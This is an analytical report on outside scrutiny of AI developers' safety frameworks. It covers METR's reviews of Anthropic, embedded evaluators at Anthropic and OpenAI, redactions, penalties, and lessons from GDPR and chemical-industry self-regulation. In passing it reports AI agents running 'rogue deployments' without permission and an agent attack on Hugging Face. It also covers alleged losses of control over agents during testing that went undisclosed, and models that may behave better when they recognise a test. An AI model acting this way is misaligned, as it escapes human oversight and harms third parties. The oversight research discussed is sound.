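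METR warned that the follow-up might have pressured respondents. They may have misunderstood the question at first, but the worry is reasonable given Karnofsky's account of the pressure to find that models lacked dangerous abilities. Anthropic had published the original answers in another document, so a careful reader could have noticed the problem without special access.

METR's access did affect its assessment elsewhere. Anthropic told METR privately that an experiment on covert side tasks had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more worried that other experiments had undetected errors.

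Anthropic received a draft of the review on 25 February and sent back a revised report on 3 March. METR then dropped two significant and six minor issues. METR (2026) published its reviews of both versions in March, so readers can see which criticisms Anthropic addressed.

In May, METR reviewed part of a broader risk report from February, in which Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR again saw some non-public material. Anthropic's case still depended on the 16-person survey because, as METR explained, the model was too capable for most of the company's tests of autonomous work to be informative.

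This time, METR concluded that the evidence was "inadequate". The survey was small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". The argument also left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research long before it replaced every researcher. METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone, but it accepted the conclusion because of its own later tests and because nobody had publicly reported that Opus 4.6 had automated a whole field. METR published an updated review in anticipation of Anthropic's planned changes to the report.

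METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion in all three reviews, but it went from finding the evidence mostly adequate to finding it inadequate. Anyone who read only the verdicts would have missed this change. The reviews also can't show how the process would work if METR judged a risk to be high, in which case Anthropic would have much more to lose from publication.

### Who can call for a review

Anthropic's policy has given the Long-Term Benefit Trust a formal role in these reviews since April 2026. The trust's members have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors. According to Anthropic, the trust can request an outside review of a risk report. The company selects the reviewer, but the trust has to approve its choice. This makes it harder for managers to pick a friendly reviewer, if the trust is willing to refuse one.

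Anthropic can still remove sensitive material from what it publishes. In the 2025 pilot, it said it did this to prevent misuse and protect commercial secrets, and it marked every gap in the text. It also asked METR to comment publicly on the cuts. METR considered how much was missing, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether the cuts were fairly balanced against the public interest, and whether any of them affected its disagreements. It found the cuts reasonable and persuaded Anthropic to describe some of the missing information in general terms.

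Later in 2026, the redactions became a much bigger problem. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's staff estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice its earlier rate, though 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was able to publish its main conclusions and a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

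In November, the chair of a UK parliamentary committee wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, Pip White (2026), replied that the redacted information could help other developers move faster, and declined to give the committee the full report. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Readers now have METR's review as well as Anthropic's own account, but they have to take that review on trust.

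The same visit showed that the wording of a public report can matter. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

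Anthropic's public statement was consistent with these figures, but it probably left readers thinking the company was further from doubling its speed than its own staff believed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

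### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, and OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar promise. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun with six evaluators from METR, who have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment staff. Anthropic encourages employees to share information with the evaluators as they would with colleagues.

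Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in certain categories. These include customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. This is a clear improvement on the March review, when Anthropic had a general right to veto publication.

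OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has a narrower task than METR has at Anthropic. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will study models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, so its role is closer to a contractor's than an auditor's.

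The terms for the other two are in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks from early December |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models try to subvert control, and whether their reasoning would reveal it | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
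| Access | Similar to Anthropic's risk assessment staff | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems, and some researchers | A handful of models, selected tests and many past transcripts |
| Limits on publication | Redactions in set categories | Redaction of confidential information; limits on using what employees say | Redaction of non-public information; no results on internal-only models |

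OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. Transluce wrote that its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than what Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised OpenAI's choice of assessors but thought the company was retreating from Altman's pledge. OpenAI presents the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The Accord seems to ask for less than Altman promised, so OpenAI may have met its terms without keeping his pledge.

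Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, which is a serious limit because some of the worst incidents of 2026 involved models that companies hadn't yet released. It will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone other than the managers will read them.

The restriction on Apollo's use of employee conversations may matter just as much. Apollo can publish what an employee says only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings. But suppose an engineer tells Apollo that the team had too little time to run a test properly. If no document records this and OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined to do so and how that limits Apollo's conclusions. Remarks of this kind were very informative in studies of GDPR.

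METR has also inspected how AI companies monitor their internal agents. It found that the monitoring covered less than intended, and the companies then made changes.

### How independent the reviewers are

Money looks like the smallest problem for outside reviewers. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its work there, apart from free use of the company's models. According to IT之家's Chinese news report *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), METR also refuses donations from AI companies and their employees, and relies on individuals, charities and public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Transluce isn't accepting payment from OpenAI either, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. Neither group depends on fees from the companies it examines, whereas TRUSTe did when it sold privacy seals.

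Outside reviewers depend on the companies for access. Transluce can ask to see more, but OpenAI decides whether to allow it. Transluce can take a disagreement to OpenAI's executives or to the board's safety committee, and it will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. That gives OpenAI a reason to grant requests, but Transluce can't force it to.

METR has openly described how this dependence affects its work. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, along with information about how they used and monitored those models. METR concluded that AI agents at these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't have made them very hard to stop.

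The companies had no right to approve the report as a whole, but they could withdraw any time before approving the use of their information, and METR would not have told anyone. They could also redact non-public details, and METR mentioned redactions only when it thought the missing information was highly relevant to its conclusions. METR admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It did so partly because it needs good relationships with them. These admissions make METR more credible, but they also mean that its silence about a company isn't evidence that the company did well.

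Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. He argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to step aside. He adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke its access.

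Gyges is right that METR can't compel Anthropic to do anything. A bank examiner, to use Anthropic's own comparison, has a regulator's powers and doesn't need the bank's goodwill. But METR's published reviews seem independent. It called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May and questioned the company's position on its own threshold in November. So far, METR hasn't had to tell the public that one of Anthropic's models was too dangerous to use, which would be a much harder test of its independence.

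### No routine check on adherence

None of this work is a regular check that a developer follows its own framework. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) found little evidence that outside assurance covered compliance with safety frameworks. They found that it mostly covered narrower subjects, such as a model's abilities or a company's information security.

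A year later, still no developer appears to have published a recurring outside audit that checks its framework promise by promise. Amodei pledged in September that embedded evaluators would "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments", so METR may eventually do this at Anthropic. But METR's published work there has covered the size of the risks and the speed of research, and OpenAI's assessors are looking at alignment and monitoring.

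Anthropic's 2024 self-review suggests what such an audit might find. Besides the late round of tests, Anthropic acknowledged that some tests had left out basic techniques for getting a model to perform at its best, so they could have understated its abilities. In one area, the tests also weren't designed to establish the safety margin that the policy required. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It may have been right, but outsiders had only the company's own assessment.

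Gomez and colleagues propose that developers set up internal audit functions, as banks and listed companies commonly do. Internal auditors check whether a company's controls work and report directly to its board. At an AI developer, they could examine three things:

- the model, including whether tests of dangerous abilities are reliable;
- the systems around it, such as access controls, monitoring and protection against theft;
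- the company's decision-making, including who can stop a release and what happens when an employee raises a concern.

Checks on models give the most direct evidence of danger, but they need scarce experts and quickly go out of date as models and attack methods change. Decision-making changes more slowly and is cheaper to audit. For example, an auditor who couldn't judge the tests could still establish whether the executive who approved a release had seen the latest results.

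Gomez and colleagues see advantages in having an employee lead the audits with help from outside specialists. The employee can see secrets that the company wouldn't show a visitor, and the specialists add expertise and make the results more credible. But the company pays its internal auditors, as it does a data protection officer under GDPR, and it can keep their reports private, so the board might learn that staff had ignored the framework while the public went on trusting it. Illinois will require independent audits from 2028, and developers will have to publish at least part of those.

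## Whether the GDPR pattern carries over to AI safety frameworks

In the largest cookie test, about two-thirds of the "reject" buttons didn't stop the tracking they should have stopped. It is tempting to conclude that AI safety frameworks are just as unreliable, but that conclusion depends on four premises:

1. Companies used GDPR compliance as a signal that people could trust them.
2. The signal was only loosely connected to how companies handled data.
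3. Certain conditions, such as weak enforcement, explain why the connection was loose.
4. AI safety frameworks exist under the same conditions.

If all four are true, outsiders should also expect a loose connection between frameworks and practice. The argument doesn't cover how often frameworks fail, so it doesn't imply that developers break two-thirds of their promises.

### What the GDPR evidence supports

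Most of the company executives interviewed saw compliance as a minimum standard that won them no customers. This is the main problem for the claim that companies used compliance as a signal. But the executives also feared the damage if they failed to comply, and a company can display its compliance for that reason alone. So companies did use compliance as a signal, but mostly to avoid that damage.

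AI developers have been more ambitious with their safety frameworks than companies writing privacy notices. OpenAI wants its framework to earn the trust of the public, governments and its rivals, and Anthropic promised to pause in some circumstances, though no law required it to. A company that wants to avoid blame has a reason to write a document that is hard to fault, but one that wants credit has a reason to promise more than it can deliver and retreat later. Overpromising is less tempting for a company writing a privacy notice.

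Although GDPR compliance was loosely connected to practice, EU firms ended up storing about a quarter less data than they otherwise would have. Companies seem to have been more likely to keep promises that cost them little than promises about advertising cookies, which bring in money. Delaying a profitable model costs an AI developer much more than publishing a report on time, so GDPR gives more reason to doubt promises to delay models than promises to publish reports.

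The explanation for the loose connection between privacy notices and software is the weakest part of the argument. Developers have described how the two drift apart, but nobody has changed one condition at a time to see which matters most. The evidence is strongest for enforcement, since French sites added ways to refuse cookies after the regulator fined Google and Facebook, though some of these options may not have worked. Making violations visible wasn't enough without someone to act on them, since some sites ignored refusals even though anyone with the right software could have caught them.

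### Whether safety frameworks share the conditions

| Condition | GDPR | AI safety frameworks | Compared with GDPR, AI claims should be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standard | Legislators, with regulators and courts interpreting it | Mostly the developer, which can revise it | Less reliable |
| Whether outsiders can see the practice | Cookies, but not storage or reuse of data | Some behaviour of released models, but not training or internal use | Less reliable |
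| Maximum penalty | 4% of worldwide turnover | $1 million per violation in California; 3% of turnover under the EU's AI Act | Less reliable in California |
| Likelihood of a penalty | Low: about 1.3% of investigations end in a fine | Unknown: no public penalty yet for breaking a framework | Unclear |
| Checkers' access | Regulators can enter premises; researchers mostly use a browser | A few reviewers work inside companies, with permission | Unclear |
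| Audience | Customers, business clients and regulators | Governments, rivals, staff and the public | More reliable |
| Number of companies | Almost every company that handles Europeans' data | At least twelve with a published framework | More reliable |

The conditions differ on nearly every row, which is a serious objection to the fourth premise. But the differences don't all favour the developers.

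Regulators can scrutinize companies more easily when there are few of them. Wolff, Lehr and Yoo (2024) report in *Lessons from GDPR for AI Policymaking* that GDPR fines had passed €4 billion by June 2023 and that 86% of the total fell on Meta, Google and Amazon. Regulators could give all the leading AI developers the kind of attention those three received. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office reports in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that a coalition of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in.

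Safety frameworks also have a more expert audience than privacy notices. Few people read a privacy notice in full, while rivals, campaigners and former employees study safety frameworks line by line. Current staff can compare the text with what they see at work, and SB 53 protects some of those who object. Morrison Foerster (2025) notes that a whistleblower has a right to monthly updates on the company's investigation. But *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. Legislators also removed contractors from the protection, according to a California Legislature analysis. A contractor who tests models for dangerous abilities may therefore have to rely on other laws.

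METR's evaluators inside Anthropic can see far more than a researcher with a browser, but only with the company's permission.

Other differences make developers' claims harder to trust. A developer that fails to follow its framework can revise it, which a website owner can't do with GDPR. California's legislators also dropped a plan to make developers publish risk assessments of models they use internally, so outsiders know least about these models, the kind involved in some of the worst incidents of 2026. Tests of AI safeguards are also immature. An AI model, unlike a cookie, might behave better when it recognises a test, so even a reviewer with full access could misjudge whether a safeguard works.

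### What a penalty is worth

For a company with a worldwide turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $800 million under GDPR (4%) and $600 million under the AI Act (3%). SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation, or 0.005% of that turnover, so California would have to prove 800 violations to match GDPR's maximum.

California came close to having larger penalties, but Governor Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the earlier bill capped penalties at 10% of the cost of the computing used to train a model for a first violation, and 30% for later ones. For a model that took $500 million of computing to train, the caps would have been $50 million and $150 million.

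The likelihood of a penalty matters as much as its size. A 1% chance of an $800 million fine costs a company $8 million on average. Raising the chance to 10% makes that $80 million, and so does raising the fine to $8 billion. A 1 in 800 chance of an $800 million fine costs $1 million on average, the same as SB 53's maximum penalty if it were certain to be imposed.

Suppose a developer could save $5 million by skipping a test that its framework requires. An $800 million fine would outweigh the saving if the chance of paying it were above 0.625%. A single $1 million penalty wouldn't outweigh it even if the developer were sure to pay, although the bad publicity might.

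GDPR deters companies less than its maximum fines suggest. Zhou (2025) blames its reliance on national authorities, which led to inconsistent and inefficient enforcement. Much of the AI Act depends on national authorities too, but a single EU AI Office is responsible for supervising general-purpose models, which Zhou thinks may be more efficient.

Ziosi and colleagues view SB 53 differently, as a way to generate evidence for better laws later, so a low penalty may matter less than what developers disclose. But the disclosures are useful only if they are accurate and cover the important events. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, fell outside the act's reporting rules. This may be partly because legislators, before passing the bill, limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

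### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) lists claims under the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance provisions but mentions none under SB 53. According to the complaint, about 700 AI agents attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had told the public about only 27.

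No court has ruled on these allegations. In August, OpenAI had said that it was adding stronger isolation and more monitoring, and that the incident hadn't affected customer data. It was presumably referring to its own customers, since Hugging Face found that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets.

California is trying to penalise OpenAI partly for what the company told the public about safety. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) accuses OpenAI of "knowingly" developing and testing models without adequate safeguards while misleading the public. If the state wins, giving a false impression of safety could become costly for a developer even where its framework is too vague to enforce.

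The cost to OpenAI depends on what counts as a violation. The Unfair Competition Law allows a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, and Bonta has sued two OpenAI entities. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both, the total would be only $400,000. If it counted each person who saw a misleading statement, the total could be enormous. Bonta also wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits it made from the alleged violations.

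### What Wolff, Lehr and Yoo learned from GDPR

Wolff, Lehr and Yoo compared GDPR with the AI Act while the Act was still a draft, and expected the Act to be harder to enforce. A data protection authority can prove that an AI developer broke GDPR by showing that it trained a model on personal data without a legal ground. It is much less clear what a regulator would have to show to prove that a developer did too little about a model's risks.

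Wolff and colleagues criticised the draft for relying on companies to define their own standards for reducing risk. They suspected that regulators had delegated this task for fear of lacking the technical expertise to do it themselves. SB 53 similarly relies on companies, so it has the same weakness wherever a developer's promises are vague.

They also noticed that many of the largest GDPR fines were for data breaches, which were already punishable under the EU's previous privacy law. They inferred that regulators might be slow to use the AI Act's new provisions too. Bonta's suit fits this expectation because he relied on older laws during SB 53's first year.

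GDPR has already changed one AI developer's conduct quickly. Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT on 31 March 2023 over four potential violations, then let it return on 28 April after OpenAI made changes, though these didn't appear to resolve all the authority's concerns. A regulator that can keep a product off the market may therefore not need a large fine to change a developer's conduct.

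### Testing the predictions

If the GDPR pattern carries over, it should help to explain what has happened to safety frameworks so far.

| What GDPR would lead one to expect | What has happened with AI developers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Texts go out of date | OpenAI released its first Critical model without the framework update it had expected to make; Anthropic revised its policy several times in 2026 | Borne out at OpenAI, contradicted at Anthropic |
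| Companies prefer broad wording | OpenAI promises to "sufficiently minimize" risk but sets no passing score | Borne out |
| Companies read their duties narrowly | OpenAI, Google and xAI each argued that a promise didn't apply to a particular model | Borne out |
| The parts that outsiders see improve first | OpenAI's public products had protections that its test environment lacked | Borne out in one case |
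| Companies keep quiet about their own failures | Anthropic published many; OpenAI disclosed the break-in but allegedly left out most other incidents | Contradicted at Anthropic, disputed at OpenAI |
| Penalties drive change | No developer has publicly paid a penalty for breaking its framework | Untested |

These results are weaker evidence than a successful forecast, because anyone who picks the predictions now already knows what happened.

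Even where the pattern matches, the cause may differ. Privacy notices often go out of date because nobody reports a small change to the software. OpenAI's framework went out of date while the company was rewriting it, during one of its most closely watched releases, so the cause there looks more like a lack of time than a lack of attention.

The prediction about penalties could still be wrong. Anthropic built its safeguards against biological weapons and OpenAI paused some of its work without anyone fining them first. Fear of future laws, competition for staff and concern about the danger may influence AI developers more than they influence the owner of an ordinary website. Bonta's suit could be a first test of whether other developers respond by changing what they do, and not just what they publish.

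### The chemical industry's experience

American chemical companies tried something closer to a safety framework in 1989, when their trade association created the Responsible Care programme. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The association required every member to adopt the programme, which had ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices.

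Companies chose most of their own targets, as AI developers do in their safety frameworks. One code required "ongoing reduction" of waste but set no amount. Members assessed their own progress each year. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and it had never expelled a member for falling short.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, examined whether members polluted less, using emissions reports from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms. They weighted each chemical by toxicity, so a pound of the most dangerous kind counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of production.

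Members were dirtier than other firms in the same line of business, though King and Lenox acknowledge that they may have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully. Members also improved more slowly in some analyses, but this difference disappeared when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. No analysis showed members improving faster. The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half, so a typical member could have advertised a real improvement that the programme probably hadn't caused.

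They warn that a shared programme can create a "smoke screen" by making good and bad companies look alike, which could also happen with safety frameworks. The finding that dirtier firms joined is less relevant, because most leading AI developers already have a framework, so having one no longer shows which developers are careful.

King and Lenox suggested that such programmes may need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders". Responsible Care made outside certification compulsory from 2005, but two studies found no clear benefit. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) studied 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no clear average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no statistically significant effect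 on accidents across 1,136 facilities.

A certifier can confirm that a company follows its management system without making the system any better at preventing harm. Illinois's annual AI audits could have the same weakness if auditors check whether a developer followed its framework but not whether its safeguards work.

### Where voluntary standards did better

Research on ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, is more encouraging. The standard's monitoring and penalties are weak, but *Covenants with weak swords* found that among over 3,000 US facilities, certified ones cut their emissions more than uncertified ones. Potoski and Prakash (2005) studied nearly 3,700 facilities and estimated that certified ones obeyed the law better than they would have without certification. They accounted for each facility's past record, since companies that already behaved well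 might have been more likely to join.

Other research on ISO 14001 has had mixed results, and companies that put little time or money into the standard seem to have gained little from it. The facilities in both of these studies also had to meet legal limits under the US Clean Air Act, whatever the voluntary standard required. A voluntary framework may work better when it adds to such limits than when it replaces them.

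American nuclear power companies also regulated themselves, through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. King and Lenox cite Joseph Rees, who judged the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The institute had few members, they faced limited competition, and a government regulator backed it. The institute twice showed the regulator its assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown.

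King later drew a similar lesson from a wider range of programmes. According to Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he thinks effective programmes use pressure from governments or campaign groups and have someone impartial judge compliance. Like nuclear operators, AI developers are few, but they compete much harder than the operators did. METR can judge compliance impartially, but unlike the nuclear regulator, it can't order a company to stop.
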